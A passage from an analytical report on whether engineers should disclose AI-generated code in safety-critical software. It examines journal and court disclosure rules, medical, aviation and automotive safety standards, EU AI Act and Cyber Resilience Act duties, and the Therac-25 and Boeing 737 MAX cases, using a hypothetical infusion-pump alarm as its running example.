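Evidence from real projects is milder but harder to interpret. Kraishan compared 311 pull requests that explicitly credited an AI with 2,897 that mentioned one without explicitly crediting it. The first group received 21% more comments, and the share of comments containing a question was 23% higher. Both effects were small by the usual statistical measures. The number of reviews did not differ significantly, and the tone of the comments was close to neutral in both groups.

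Kraishan describes this as a small "scrutiny tax" on openness. However, the comparison group consisted largely of changes such as adding support for Copilot, not undisclosed AI-written code. The two groups may have attracted different questions because they contained different kinds of work. To measure the effect of openness, a researcher would need to compare similar AI-written changes with and without disclosure. Even if disclosure does prompt extra questions, that isn't always a drawback. If the pump's reviewer had asked why the alarm ignored brief jumps in pressure, the patient would have benefited.

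A simple calculation shows when an engineer who cared only about her reputation would disclose. Let D be the trust she loses by disclosing, E the trust she loses if someone exposes her, and p the chance of exposure. She would disclose only if

D < p × E.

If an engineer would lose twice as much trust by being exposed as by disclosing her AI use, she would do better to hide it unless the chance of exposure was above 50%. A detector whose flags are wrong two times out of three can't bring the chance anywhere near 50%. Many engineers disclose anyway, because they are honest or because their AI agent does it for them. But a project that relies on voluntary disclosure depends on people acting against this incentive.

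### What happened in journals and courts

Scientific journals have required authors to disclose AI use for longer than most software projects have, but few authors do. He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge in AI-Assisted Academic Writing*, found that 70% of 5,114 journals had adopted AI policies, most of which required disclosure. They searched the full text of about 75,000 papers published since 2023 and found that 76 (0.1%) disclosed AI use.

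The 0.1% figure is a share of all papers, including those whose authors used no AI, so it isn't a compliance rate. Some journals also exempt help with grammar and style. Even so, AI-assisted writing was common enough by then that the true level of use must have been far higher. He and Bu also found that AI writing grew just as fast at journals with policies as at those without. This is weaker evidence that the policies failed, because disclosure rules aren't meant to stop people from using AI.

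More authors declare AI use when journals ask all of them directly. *Authors Self-Disclosed Use of Artificial Intelligence in Research Submissions to 49 Biomedical Journals* (AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues, 2025) examined about 25,000 manuscripts submitted in 2024 to journals published by BMJ Group. The submission form included a question about AI use, and authors declared it for 5.7% of the manuscripts. Most of these authors said they had used AI to improve their writing.

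The American Association for Cancer Research (AACR) compared authors' declarations of AI use with the results of a text detector. According to *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews* (Naddaf, 2025), the detector found probable AI text in 23% of the abstracts submitted to AACR's journals in 2024. Fewer than 25% of authors disclosed their AI use, although AACR required it. This is the closest of these figures to a compliance rate, but it depends on the detector's accuracy. AACR banned AI from peer review in late 2023. Signs of AI in the reviews fell by half, then more than doubled by early 2024.

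Courts began to ask for AI certifications after lawyers filed briefs that cited invented cases. In 2023, Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, required lawyers to certify either that no generative AI would draft any part of their filings or that a person would check whatever it drafted. The certificate was useful because it committed lawyers to checking AI-drafted text, but the judge could learn little from it about whether a lawyer had used AI, since lawyers who had and lawyers who hadn't could both sign it truthfully. The federal appeals court that covers Texas proposed a similar rule but dropped it in 2024 after lawyers objected.

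The Federal Court of Canada requires anyone who files a document containing AI-generated content to declare this in its first paragraph. According to the court, only three or four of nearly 28,000 filings in 2024 included a declaration. Nobody knows how many should have, but it seems very unlikely that so few people had used AI.

In *Hussein v. Canada* (2025), the Federal Court discovered undeclared AI use because a lawyer had cited cases that didn't exist. It ordered him to pay $100 in costs personally. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a public database of rulings about such invented material, with more than 1,000 cases worldwide. Courts find these mistakes because anyone can look up a citation. If the lawyer had used AI and checked every case, the court would probably never have known, and his client would have suffered no harm.

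### Whether an unverifiable duty is worth having

Nearly half of the open-source AI policies that Hora and colleagues examined require people to disclose AI use. Critics of such rules argue that they burden only honest people, because nobody can verify compliance. An engineer who discloses an agent's help may seem less competent than a colleague who hides it. Reviewers may also assume that a human wrote any patch without a disclosure, and trust it more than they should.

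This is a strong objection to any rule that relies on contributors to report their own AI use and then penalizes them for admitting it. The objection is weaker when false statements can be discovered later. In a lawsuit over the pump, the patient's lawyers could compare the engineer's declaration with the agent's session log, if the manufacturer had kept the log. Honest declarations are useful even if some people lie, because reviewers can act on the ones they get. But reviewers can't treat a missing declaration as evidence that a person wrote the code.

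Recording AI use by default answers much of the objection, because engineers no longer have to disclose it themselves. Horikawa and colleagues recommend that agents record their part when the developer commits the change, in a form that survives later edits, such as signed data attached to the commit. An employer can enforce this setting on its engineers' computers, but an open-source project can't control the computers its volunteers use. The project can automatically reject commits that lack a declaration, but this wouldn't show whether a declaration was accurate. Microsoft's experience with VS Code also suggests that engineers will resent an inaccurate default record and switch it off.

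Another remedy is to keep the record but show it to fewer people. GitHub's *Footer Control* describes a setting for its automated workflows that hides the visible AI note from issues and pull requests but leaves hidden, searchable markers. A firm could similarly show its AI records only to reviewers and investigators. This would protect a consultant from clients who distrust AI on principle. It would help an employee less, because her reviewers are also the colleagues whose opinion of her competence affects her career. But clients could not use the record to decide how closely to check the work.

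Managers can reduce the penalty for disclosure by promising not to count it against anyone in performance reviews or promotion decisions. They can't stop colleagues from privately thinking less of someone who discloses, and Schilke and Reimann found a penalty even when disclosure was compulsory. Recording AI use by default might do more to remove the stigma, because a mark on nearly every engineer's commits wouldn't single anyone out.

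Random audits raise the chance of exposure. Suppose the pump manufacturer compares 2% of all changes with the agents' session logs. An engineer who hides AI use in 50 changes has a 64% chance (1 − 0.98⁵⁰) that the auditors will check at least one of them. By the earlier reasoning, that would make disclosure the better choice if exposure would lose her twice as much trust as disclosure. The manufacturer would have to keep its logs for longer than 30 days or audit every month, and the audits would still miss an engineer who used a personal account.

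A detector could help the auditors choose what to check. Of the 1% of commits that one of Horikawa and colleagues' detectors scored highest, 31.6% came from agents, more than five times the share in a random sample. But auditors using the detector would spend much of their time on people who simply write long commit messages, so they should choose at least some changes at random and never treat a high score as proof.

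Open-source maintainers can't audit in this way because they have no access to a volunteer's session logs. They can pick a few patches at random and ask the contributors to explain how the code works and what could go wrong. Maintainers would learn whether anyone could answer questions about a patch, but not who or what wrote it, because a contributor could pass after studying an agent's output or fail after typing every line without understanding it.

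## Safety standards and reporting duties that make disclosure useful

A note that an AI wrote part of a program is more useful if someone must act on it. Some safety standards, in use long before coding agents existed, require extra work depending on how a component was developed. A manufacturer that has no development records for a component, or relies on a tool whose output nobody checks, must find other evidence that the product is safe.

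### Software of unknown provenance

IEC 62304, the main international standard for medical device software, has a category called SOUP, short for software of unknown provenance. According to the Johner Institute, a consultancy for device makers, SOUP covers two kinds of component. One is existing, generally available software made for another purpose, such as an open-source library for handling dates. The other is older software without adequate development records, which can include the manufacturer's own code from a different product.

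The extra work depends on how much harm a failure could do. Software in Class A can't injure anyone, a failure in Class B could cause a minor injury, and one in Class C could kill or seriously injure someone. Manufacturers must identify SOUP in every class. For Classes B and C, the clauses listed in OpenRegulatory's *SOUP List (Software of Unknown Provenance)* also require the manufacturer to state what it needs the component to do and what hardware and software the component needs to run. The manufacturer must then work out how a failure could endanger a patient and check published lists of the component's known faults. For an operating system, it need only specify the functions that the device uses.

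The infusion pump's smoothing routine fits neither part of the definition well, because the agent wrote it for the pump. The Johner Institute discusses a similar question about linkers, which join compiled pieces of code into a finished program. One auditor wanted to treat what a linker adds as SOUP, but the Institute disagrees because a linker doesn't create components and its output didn't exist beforehand. Only the second reason applies to a coding agent, since it does create components. That reason is probably enough to make the agent a tool and the routine the manufacturer's own code.

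But if the agent installs a public library to do the smoothing, that library is SOUP, even though no person chose it. A manufacturer might also be tempted to call the routine itself SOUP so that it could argue it didn't need the design documents required for its own code. A 2015 amendment limits this by ruling out the label for a device's entire software system. An auditor should also be sceptical when a manufacturer applies the label to a single routine that it recently asked an agent to write.

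### The pump change, step by step

A late blockage alarm can kill a patient, so the alarm software belongs in Class C. Under IEC 62304, the change would go roughly as follows:

1. The manufacturer records the hospitals' complaints about false alarms, investigates them and approves a request to change the software.
2. It separates its own code from SOUP. If the agent added a library, the manufacturer lists the library's name, maker and version, and carries out the other SOUP tasks.
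3. It analyses how the change could create a hazard or weaken an existing protection.
4. It updates the requirements and the detailed design, including what the alarm must do at each flow rate.
5. It checks the new code against the design, tests it, and repeats older tests that the change might affect.
6. It records the tools that could have affected the software, which would include the agent, and keeps them under version control.
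7. It resolves or justifies any remaining faults before it releases the update.

The third step should have exposed the problem. After a blockage, the pump keeps pushing fluid into the tube, which stretches until the pressure reaches the alarm's threshold. If this takes 0.1 millilitres of fluid, the pump reaches the threshold in six seconds at 60 millilitres an hour, but in six minutes at 1 millilitre an hour. Blockage alarms are therefore slow at low flow rates even before any smoothing. A separate standard for infusion pumps, IEC 60601-2-24, requires manufacturers to state how long the alarm can take at the pump's minimum rate. A manufacturer that repeated this measurement after the change would have found the extra delay, even without knowing that an AI had written the routine.

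The agent's involvement matters more for tool validation. The Johner Institute quotes older FDA guidance that requires manufacturers to validate software they use to design, build or test a device's software. To validate a tool, a manufacturer must show that it does its intended job reliably. This is difficult with a language model that the vendor may replace within months. In an article on language-model tools, the institute argues that a manufacturer can skip tool validation if it fully verifies the results afterwards, for instance with manual checks or automated tests.

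"Fully" is a demanding condition, because the smoothing routine passed every test the manufacturer ran and still contained the fault. A manufacturer that chooses not to validate its agent must instead put the effort into testing the agent's output, including under conditions the engineer forgot to mention in her instruction.

### Tool qualification in aircraft and cars

In aviation, most manufacturers follow the DO-178C standard to get aircraft software approved, and DO-330 explains how to qualify the tools they use. Manufacturers must qualify any tool that eliminates, reduces or automates a process DO-178C requires, unless they verify the tool's output as the standard prescribes. The amount of qualification work depends on what the tool could get wrong and how dangerous a failure of the aircraft software would be. Level A covers software whose failure could cause a catastrophic accident,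 and Level C covers major but less severe failures. Tool qualification levels run from TQL-1, the strictest, to TQL-5.

| What the tool does | For Level A software | For Level C software | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Produces part of the aircraft's software | TQL-1 | TQL-3 | An agent that writes a control routine |
| Checks the software, and its results also justify cutting other work | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | An AI reviewer that lets the team drop a separate test |
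| Checks the software and might miss a fault | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | An AI reviewer that replaces only the check it automates |

To qualify a tool at TQL-1, its developer needs requirements, design records and tests about as rigorous as those for Level A software. No vendor could easily provide these for a large language model, because nobody specified its behaviour piece by piece. An aircraft manufacturer that uses a coding agent will therefore almost certainly have to verify the code instead of qualifying the agent. For Level A, that means tracing the code to requirements, having someone other than its developer check it, and testing whether each condition in a decision can affect the outcome on its own. A routine with an unexplained extra feature should fail the tracing check.

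Under ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for cars, a team needs to qualify a tool if a fault in it could introduce an error into safety-related work or fail to detect one. The exception is when the team can justify high confidence that it would prevent or catch the error. The recommended qualification methods are stronger for more dangerous vehicle functions.

Under this rule, a carmaker could use an agent for braking software without qualifying it, as long as engineers reviewed and tested the code thoroughly. If managers later halved the review time because the agent seemed reliable, they might have to qualify the agent. That gives them a reason not to cut reviews, which an "AI-assisted" label doesn't. But the rule depends on the team judging its own checking honestly, and engineers who have approved hundreds of sound changes may overestimate how many faults they would catch.

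### Existing rules and AI-generated code

Regulators have so far written little specifically about safety software that an AI helped write. Their AI documents mostly concern AI that runs inside a product. The FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 covers devices with AI functions, and ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. The pump has no AI in it, only ordinary code that an AI wrote, so neither would apply to its alarm.

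Consultants and vendors therefore work from the existing standards. Innolitics' *How to Get Your AI-Generated, Vibe-Coded Medical Device FDA-Cleared* notes that IEC 62304 requires activities such as risk management and verification but doesn't prescribe how fast a team must work. MedTech Intelligence's *Why Gen AI is a Win for MedTech* argues that the standard's formal reviews let people examine and correct what an AI has produced. Both are probably right about what the standard permits, but a team that generates a device's code in a week will be under pressure to finish the reviews in a week too.

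Certification may catch some of the resulting faults. *Large Language Models as a (Bad) Security Norm* (2025) warns that a language model can reproduce code with known vulnerabilities, and that a notified body (an organisation that EU countries authorise to certify products) may refuse certification or take much longer to grant it. Faults that depend on an unusual combination of circumstances are harder to find. Pradeep (2026) imagines a diagnostic program that passes its tests but misclassifies results 18 months later, and nobody on the team can explain why because nobody fully wrote it. Pradeep works for a company that sells AI testing, so the scenario is partly a sales pitch. A manufacturer that had followed IEC 62304 properly would at least have a detailed design to compare with the code.

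The standards are also changing. *IEC 62304 Edition 2* (Chen, 2026) advised manufacturers in May to prepare for a second edition of that standard, with "process rigor levels" and provisions on AI. The FDA's current guidance on assuring the software that manufacturers use in production and quality management dates from 3 February 2026, according to IntuitionLabs. It lets a firm match its checks to the risk, so the firm could justify less checking for an agent that drafts meeting notes than for one that tests alarms.

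### Why the EU's AI labels don't cover source code

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act looks like a general rule for disclosing AI origin. Providers of AI systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output in a form software can read and make it detectable as AI-generated. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the article has applied since 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market by that date had until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking rule. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover.

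The marking rule doesn't cover source code. In guidelines from July, the European Commission (2026) excludes anything in a programming or configuration language that a computer is meant to run, along with comments that are an integral part of it. The Commission sees the rule as meant to prevent deception and protect trust in information, and code written for a computer has little effect on either. Vendors also needn't tell professional developers that a coding assistant is an AI, because the developers already know. The guidelines don't bind the courts, but national authorities will probably follow them.

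An AI vendor doesn't have to mark engineering designs as AI-generated if they are strictly technical, only a limited group of professionals inside the organisations concerned will use them, and safeguards keep them from outsiders. The pump manufacturer's internal sketches of a bracket could qualify. A drawing for an outside contractor wouldn't, so the vendor might have to mark it if the AI generated it as an image. The vendor doesn't have to mark the 3D mesh behind an image.

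Even where Article 50 applies, the mark only identifies the content as AI-generated and doesn't require anyone to recalculate a load or repeat a test. The European Commission designed the mark for people who might mistake a fake photograph for a real one. A contractor already assumes that software helped to make the drawing, but needs to know whether an engineer has checked the connections.

### The Air Force's risk report

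Hazard disclosure starts from evidence that a product can fail. Leveson and Turner chose as a model the risk report that the US Air Force required from contractors who built its space systems. Contractors had to give the report to the people who would use and operate the system. It described the dangerous parts and operations, assessed the risk of accidents, summarised the safety analyses and tests, and set operating limits.

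The contractor also had to record every safety-related failure during testing and what it had done to prevent another. The record covered failures on earlier missions and in other systems with similar hardware, and the contractor had to keep it up to date for as long as the system was in use. A report like this for the pump would give hospitals the lowest flow rate at which the manufacturer had tested the alarm and a list of blockage alarms that had sounded late on its other pumps.

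Leveson and Turner thought the full programme was impractical for commercial products, but that governments could require similar information. If every manufacturer had to publish its failures, none would lose customers for being the first. Leveson and Turner also wanted firms to record the reasons for design decisions, so that later changes wouldn't accidentally remove a safeguard. An agent with access to such a record would benefit from it as much as a new employee would when editing the pump's alarm.

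### Reporting duties for medical devices

When the first Therac-25 patient was injured in June 1985, American manufacturers had been required for only six months to report deaths and serious injuries to the FDA. They also had to report malfunctions likely to cause such harm if they happened again. Hospitals had no federal duty to report anything. In 1986, the General Accounting Office found that fewer than 1% of device problems in hospitals reached the FDA, and that hospitals were less likely to report the more serious ones.

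Congress responded with the Safe Medical Devices Act of 1990. If a device may have caused or contributed to a death, the hospital must now report it to both the FDA and the manufacturer within ten working days. Hospitals report serious injuries to the manufacturer, or to the FDA if they don't know who made the device. Reporting malfunctions that hurt nobody is voluntary for hospitals. Manufacturers normally have 30 days to report to the FDA, or five working days if they must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm.

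Under these rules, the hospital in Marietta would have had to tell the Therac-25's manufacturer in writing about its patient's injury, and the manufacturer would have found it harder to claim ignorance. But the Act didn't end under-reporting. After the FDA inspected 17 hospitals from late 2015, it said that some had failed to report deaths or serious injuries and that some lacked adequate reporting procedures. Manufacturers have also reported late. Everhart and colleagues, writing in the *BMJ* in 2025, examined more than four million manufacturer reports from 2019 to 2022, which don't include events that manufacturers never reported. They found that about 71% of the reports had arrived within 30 days and about 9% had taken more than six months. Many of the rest lacked usable dates.

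Reports also have to reach people who can use them. For about 20 years, the FDA let some manufacturers report certain well-known problems in summaries that it kept out of its public database. It ended the programme in 2019 and released records of more than five million such events. Doctors who had searched the database before then could have seriously underestimated how often a device failed.

The pump's late alarm would be easy to miss under any of these rules. A nurse who finds a patient with dangerously low blood pressure may think the illness has got worse, and by then the alarm is sounding as it should. She would suspect the pump only if she knew how quickly the alarm should have sounded. The test engineer who noticed the delay before release knew this, but the FDA's reporting duty generally concerns devices already on the market, so his warning would depend on the manufacturer's own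 procedures.

### What Boeing did not disclose about the 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS, flight-control software that pushed the nose down when the plane seemed to be climbing too steeply. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time and could activate repeatedly.

Boeing first intended MCAS for unusual manoeuvres at high speed, but during development it extended the software to low speeds and let it move the tail surface about four times as far. The group at the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that decided how much training pilots needed didn't learn of the extension. In November 2016, Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the MAX, noticed MCAS operating at low speed in a simulator. He wrote to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)",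 but didn't correct what he had told the group. The group's 2017 report on training left MCAS out, and most pilots had never heard of it before the first crash.

Boeing also kept quiet about a faulty warning, which was meant to appear when the plane's two angle sensors disagreed. In 2017 its engineers discovered that the warning worked only on aircraft with an optional display. Boeing judged that this didn't affect safety, planned to fix it in a later update, and didn't tell airlines or the FAA until after the first crash. A week after that crash, it sent airlines a bulletin explaining how to respond to a false sensor reading, but the bulletin didn't name MCAS. The Therac-25's manufacturer had similarly told hospitals to disable a key without describing the danger.

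Prosecutors charged Forkner with fraud in 2021. His lawyers said that Boeing's engineers had not told him about the extension and that he was a scapegoat. A jury acquitted him in March 2022 after deliberating for less than two hours. No other individual was charged over the MAX.

Boeing had already admitted in January 2021 that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group. It agreed to pay $2.5 billion, mostly to airlines, in return for a deferred prosecution. In 2024 the Justice Department said Boeing had broken that agreement. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the plea deal. The two sides then made a new agreement, worth about $1.1 billion, that required no guilty plea. The same judge dismissed the case in November 2025 over the objections of many victims' families and despite criticizing the agreement himself.

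The case suggests that criminal law is a poor way to enforce disclosure. Jurors had to decide what one pilot knew and intended, although the information had passed through many people. In December 2020, Congress took a more direct approach, requiring manufacturers to give the FAA safety-critical information about systems such as MCAS and extending whistleblower protection to manufacturers' employees. The disclosure duty concerns how a system behaves. MCAS was clearly Boeing's system, and its software did what Boeing had specified, so knowing who wrote the code would not have helped the pilots.

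### The Cyber Resilience Act

Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report some security problems in software and connected devices. *Get Ready* (Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a change from mainly voluntary sharing to a legal obligation. NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* notes that most of the Act's other requirements don't apply until December 2027.

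The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* requires manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents that affect a product's security. A vulnerability is actively exploited if there is reliable evidence that an attacker has used it. If a manufacturer learns at 9 am on a Monday that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its home router's AI-written login code, it must send an early warning by 9 am on Tuesday and a fuller notification by 9 am on Thursday. Its final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. For a severe incident, the final report is due a month after the fuller notification.

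The manufacturer files each report once, on a platform run by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. The report goes to ENISA and to the response team in the manufacturer's home country. That team passes it on to other countries where the product is available, but can delay this if spreading the details would create a greater security risk. The manufacturer must also inform affected users and, where necessary, tell them how to protect themselves.

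ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists the fields in the form. The early warning requires little more than the manufacturer, the product and a title. Later stages require the nature of the problem, its severity and impact, and what users can do about it. No field records whether an AI wrote the code. The final report on an incident must include the likely threat or root cause, so a manufacturer could mention an agent there if it mattered.

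The Act doesn't cover medical devices, cars or certified aircraft equipment, which have their own rules. Even if it covered the pump, the manufacturer probably wouldn't have to report the late alarm, because no attacker was involved. Manufacturers also don't have to report a vulnerability they find before anyone exploits it, though ENISA plans to accept voluntary reports of vulnerabilities and near misses from anyone. Many firms may not be ready. Greenbone's *The September 2026 CRA Deadline* (2026) cites a survey in which 66% of software producers were unfamiliar with the Act. Greenbone sells security products, but the survey came from two open-source organisations.

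### Comparing the duties

| Duty | Trigger | Content | Recipient | Consequence of ignoring it | Protection for the reporter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOUP rules (IEC 62304) | A component is generally available or lacks adequate records | Version, requirements, known faults, effects of failure | The manufacturer's own files, which a certifier may inspect | Delayed or refused certification | None in the standard |
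| Tool qualification (DO-330) | Nobody otherwise verifies a tool's output | Evidence that the tool works as intended | The aviation authority | The authority won't accept the tool's results as evidence | None in the standard |
| AI Act, Article 50 marking | An AI system generates text, images, audio or video | A machine-readable mark | Anyone who checks the content | Fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | Not relevant, as the marking is automatic |
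| US device reports | Death or serious injury; for manufacturers, also dangerous malfunctions | What happened, to whom, and with which device | The FDA, the manufacturer or both | FDA enforcement | A report isn't an admission of fault, and private lawsuits generally can't use a hospital's report |
| Cyber Resilience Act reports | An exploited vulnerability or severe security incident | Nature, severity, impact and remedies | A national response team, ENISA and affected users | Fine of up to €15 million or 2.5% of turnover | Reporting doesn't in itself increase liability |

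The duties at the top of the table apply before anyone gets hurt, while reports to the FDA and ENISA usually come after harm or an attack. But a hazard report is harder to suppress completely than an AI label on working code, because an injured patient or a hacked customer may complain to someone else, and a regulator can then ask why the manufacturer kept quiet.

The protections in the last column mainly benefit organisations and wouldn't stop the pump manufacturer from dismissing the test engineer for insisting on a report. EU law protects workers who report breaches of product safety rules. US federal law protects employees in aviation but has no equivalent specifically for medical devices, so in the US the engineer would depend on more general laws, many of them state laws. NASA's confidential reporting system offers stronger protection. Since 1976, pilots and other aviation workers have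 been able to use it to report their own mistakes, and those who report within ten days can usually avoid an FAA penalty for an unintentional violation.

### When origin matters

The accidents seem to support disclosing hazards much more strongly than disclosing where a design or code came from. In the Challenger and 737 MAX accidents, people lacked warnings that others already had, not information about who had made the faulty part. The Therac-25 is the difficult case, because the hospitals lacked warnings about earlier overdoses and the manufacturer had also lost track of where its code came from.

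The reused Therac-20 routines would count as SOUP today if the manufacturer had no adequate records of their development. Its engineers would have to ask how the routines could fail in the new machine and look for known faults, though they might find none. When students typed carelessly on the Therac-20, the error did no more than blow fuses, and a hospital might never have reported such a nuisance. Someone needed to know both that the fuses were blowing and that the same code was running on a machine without the Therac-20's protective circuits.

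Origin records are therefore most valuable for working out where else a hazard may exist. The Johner Institute gives the example of Log4j, a widely used logging library in which researchers found a severe flaw in 2021. Firms with a list of their components could quickly look up which products contained the library, while other firms had to search. For the same reason, the Air Force wanted contractors to report failures in other systems with similar hardware.

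This works less well for code that an agent wrote from scratch. A SOUP component has other users, who find and publish its faults, whereas the pump's smoothing routine exists only in the pump. A record of the model's version could help the manufacturer find other routines with the same kind of mistake, but only after somebody had discovered the mistake and reported it.

The accidents may also make hazard disclosure look more useful than it is, because investigators search for ignored warnings and often find them. Accidents without any warning get less attention because they offer no such lesson. AI-generated code could make them more common if nobody understands the code well enough to worry about it. In those cases nobody knows of a hazard to disclose yet, but knowing where the code came from can still help if it leads someone to look for one, as the SOUP rules might have done for the Therac-25's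 reused routines. Once patients had been hurt, though, hospitals needed to hear about the overdoses before the history of the code.
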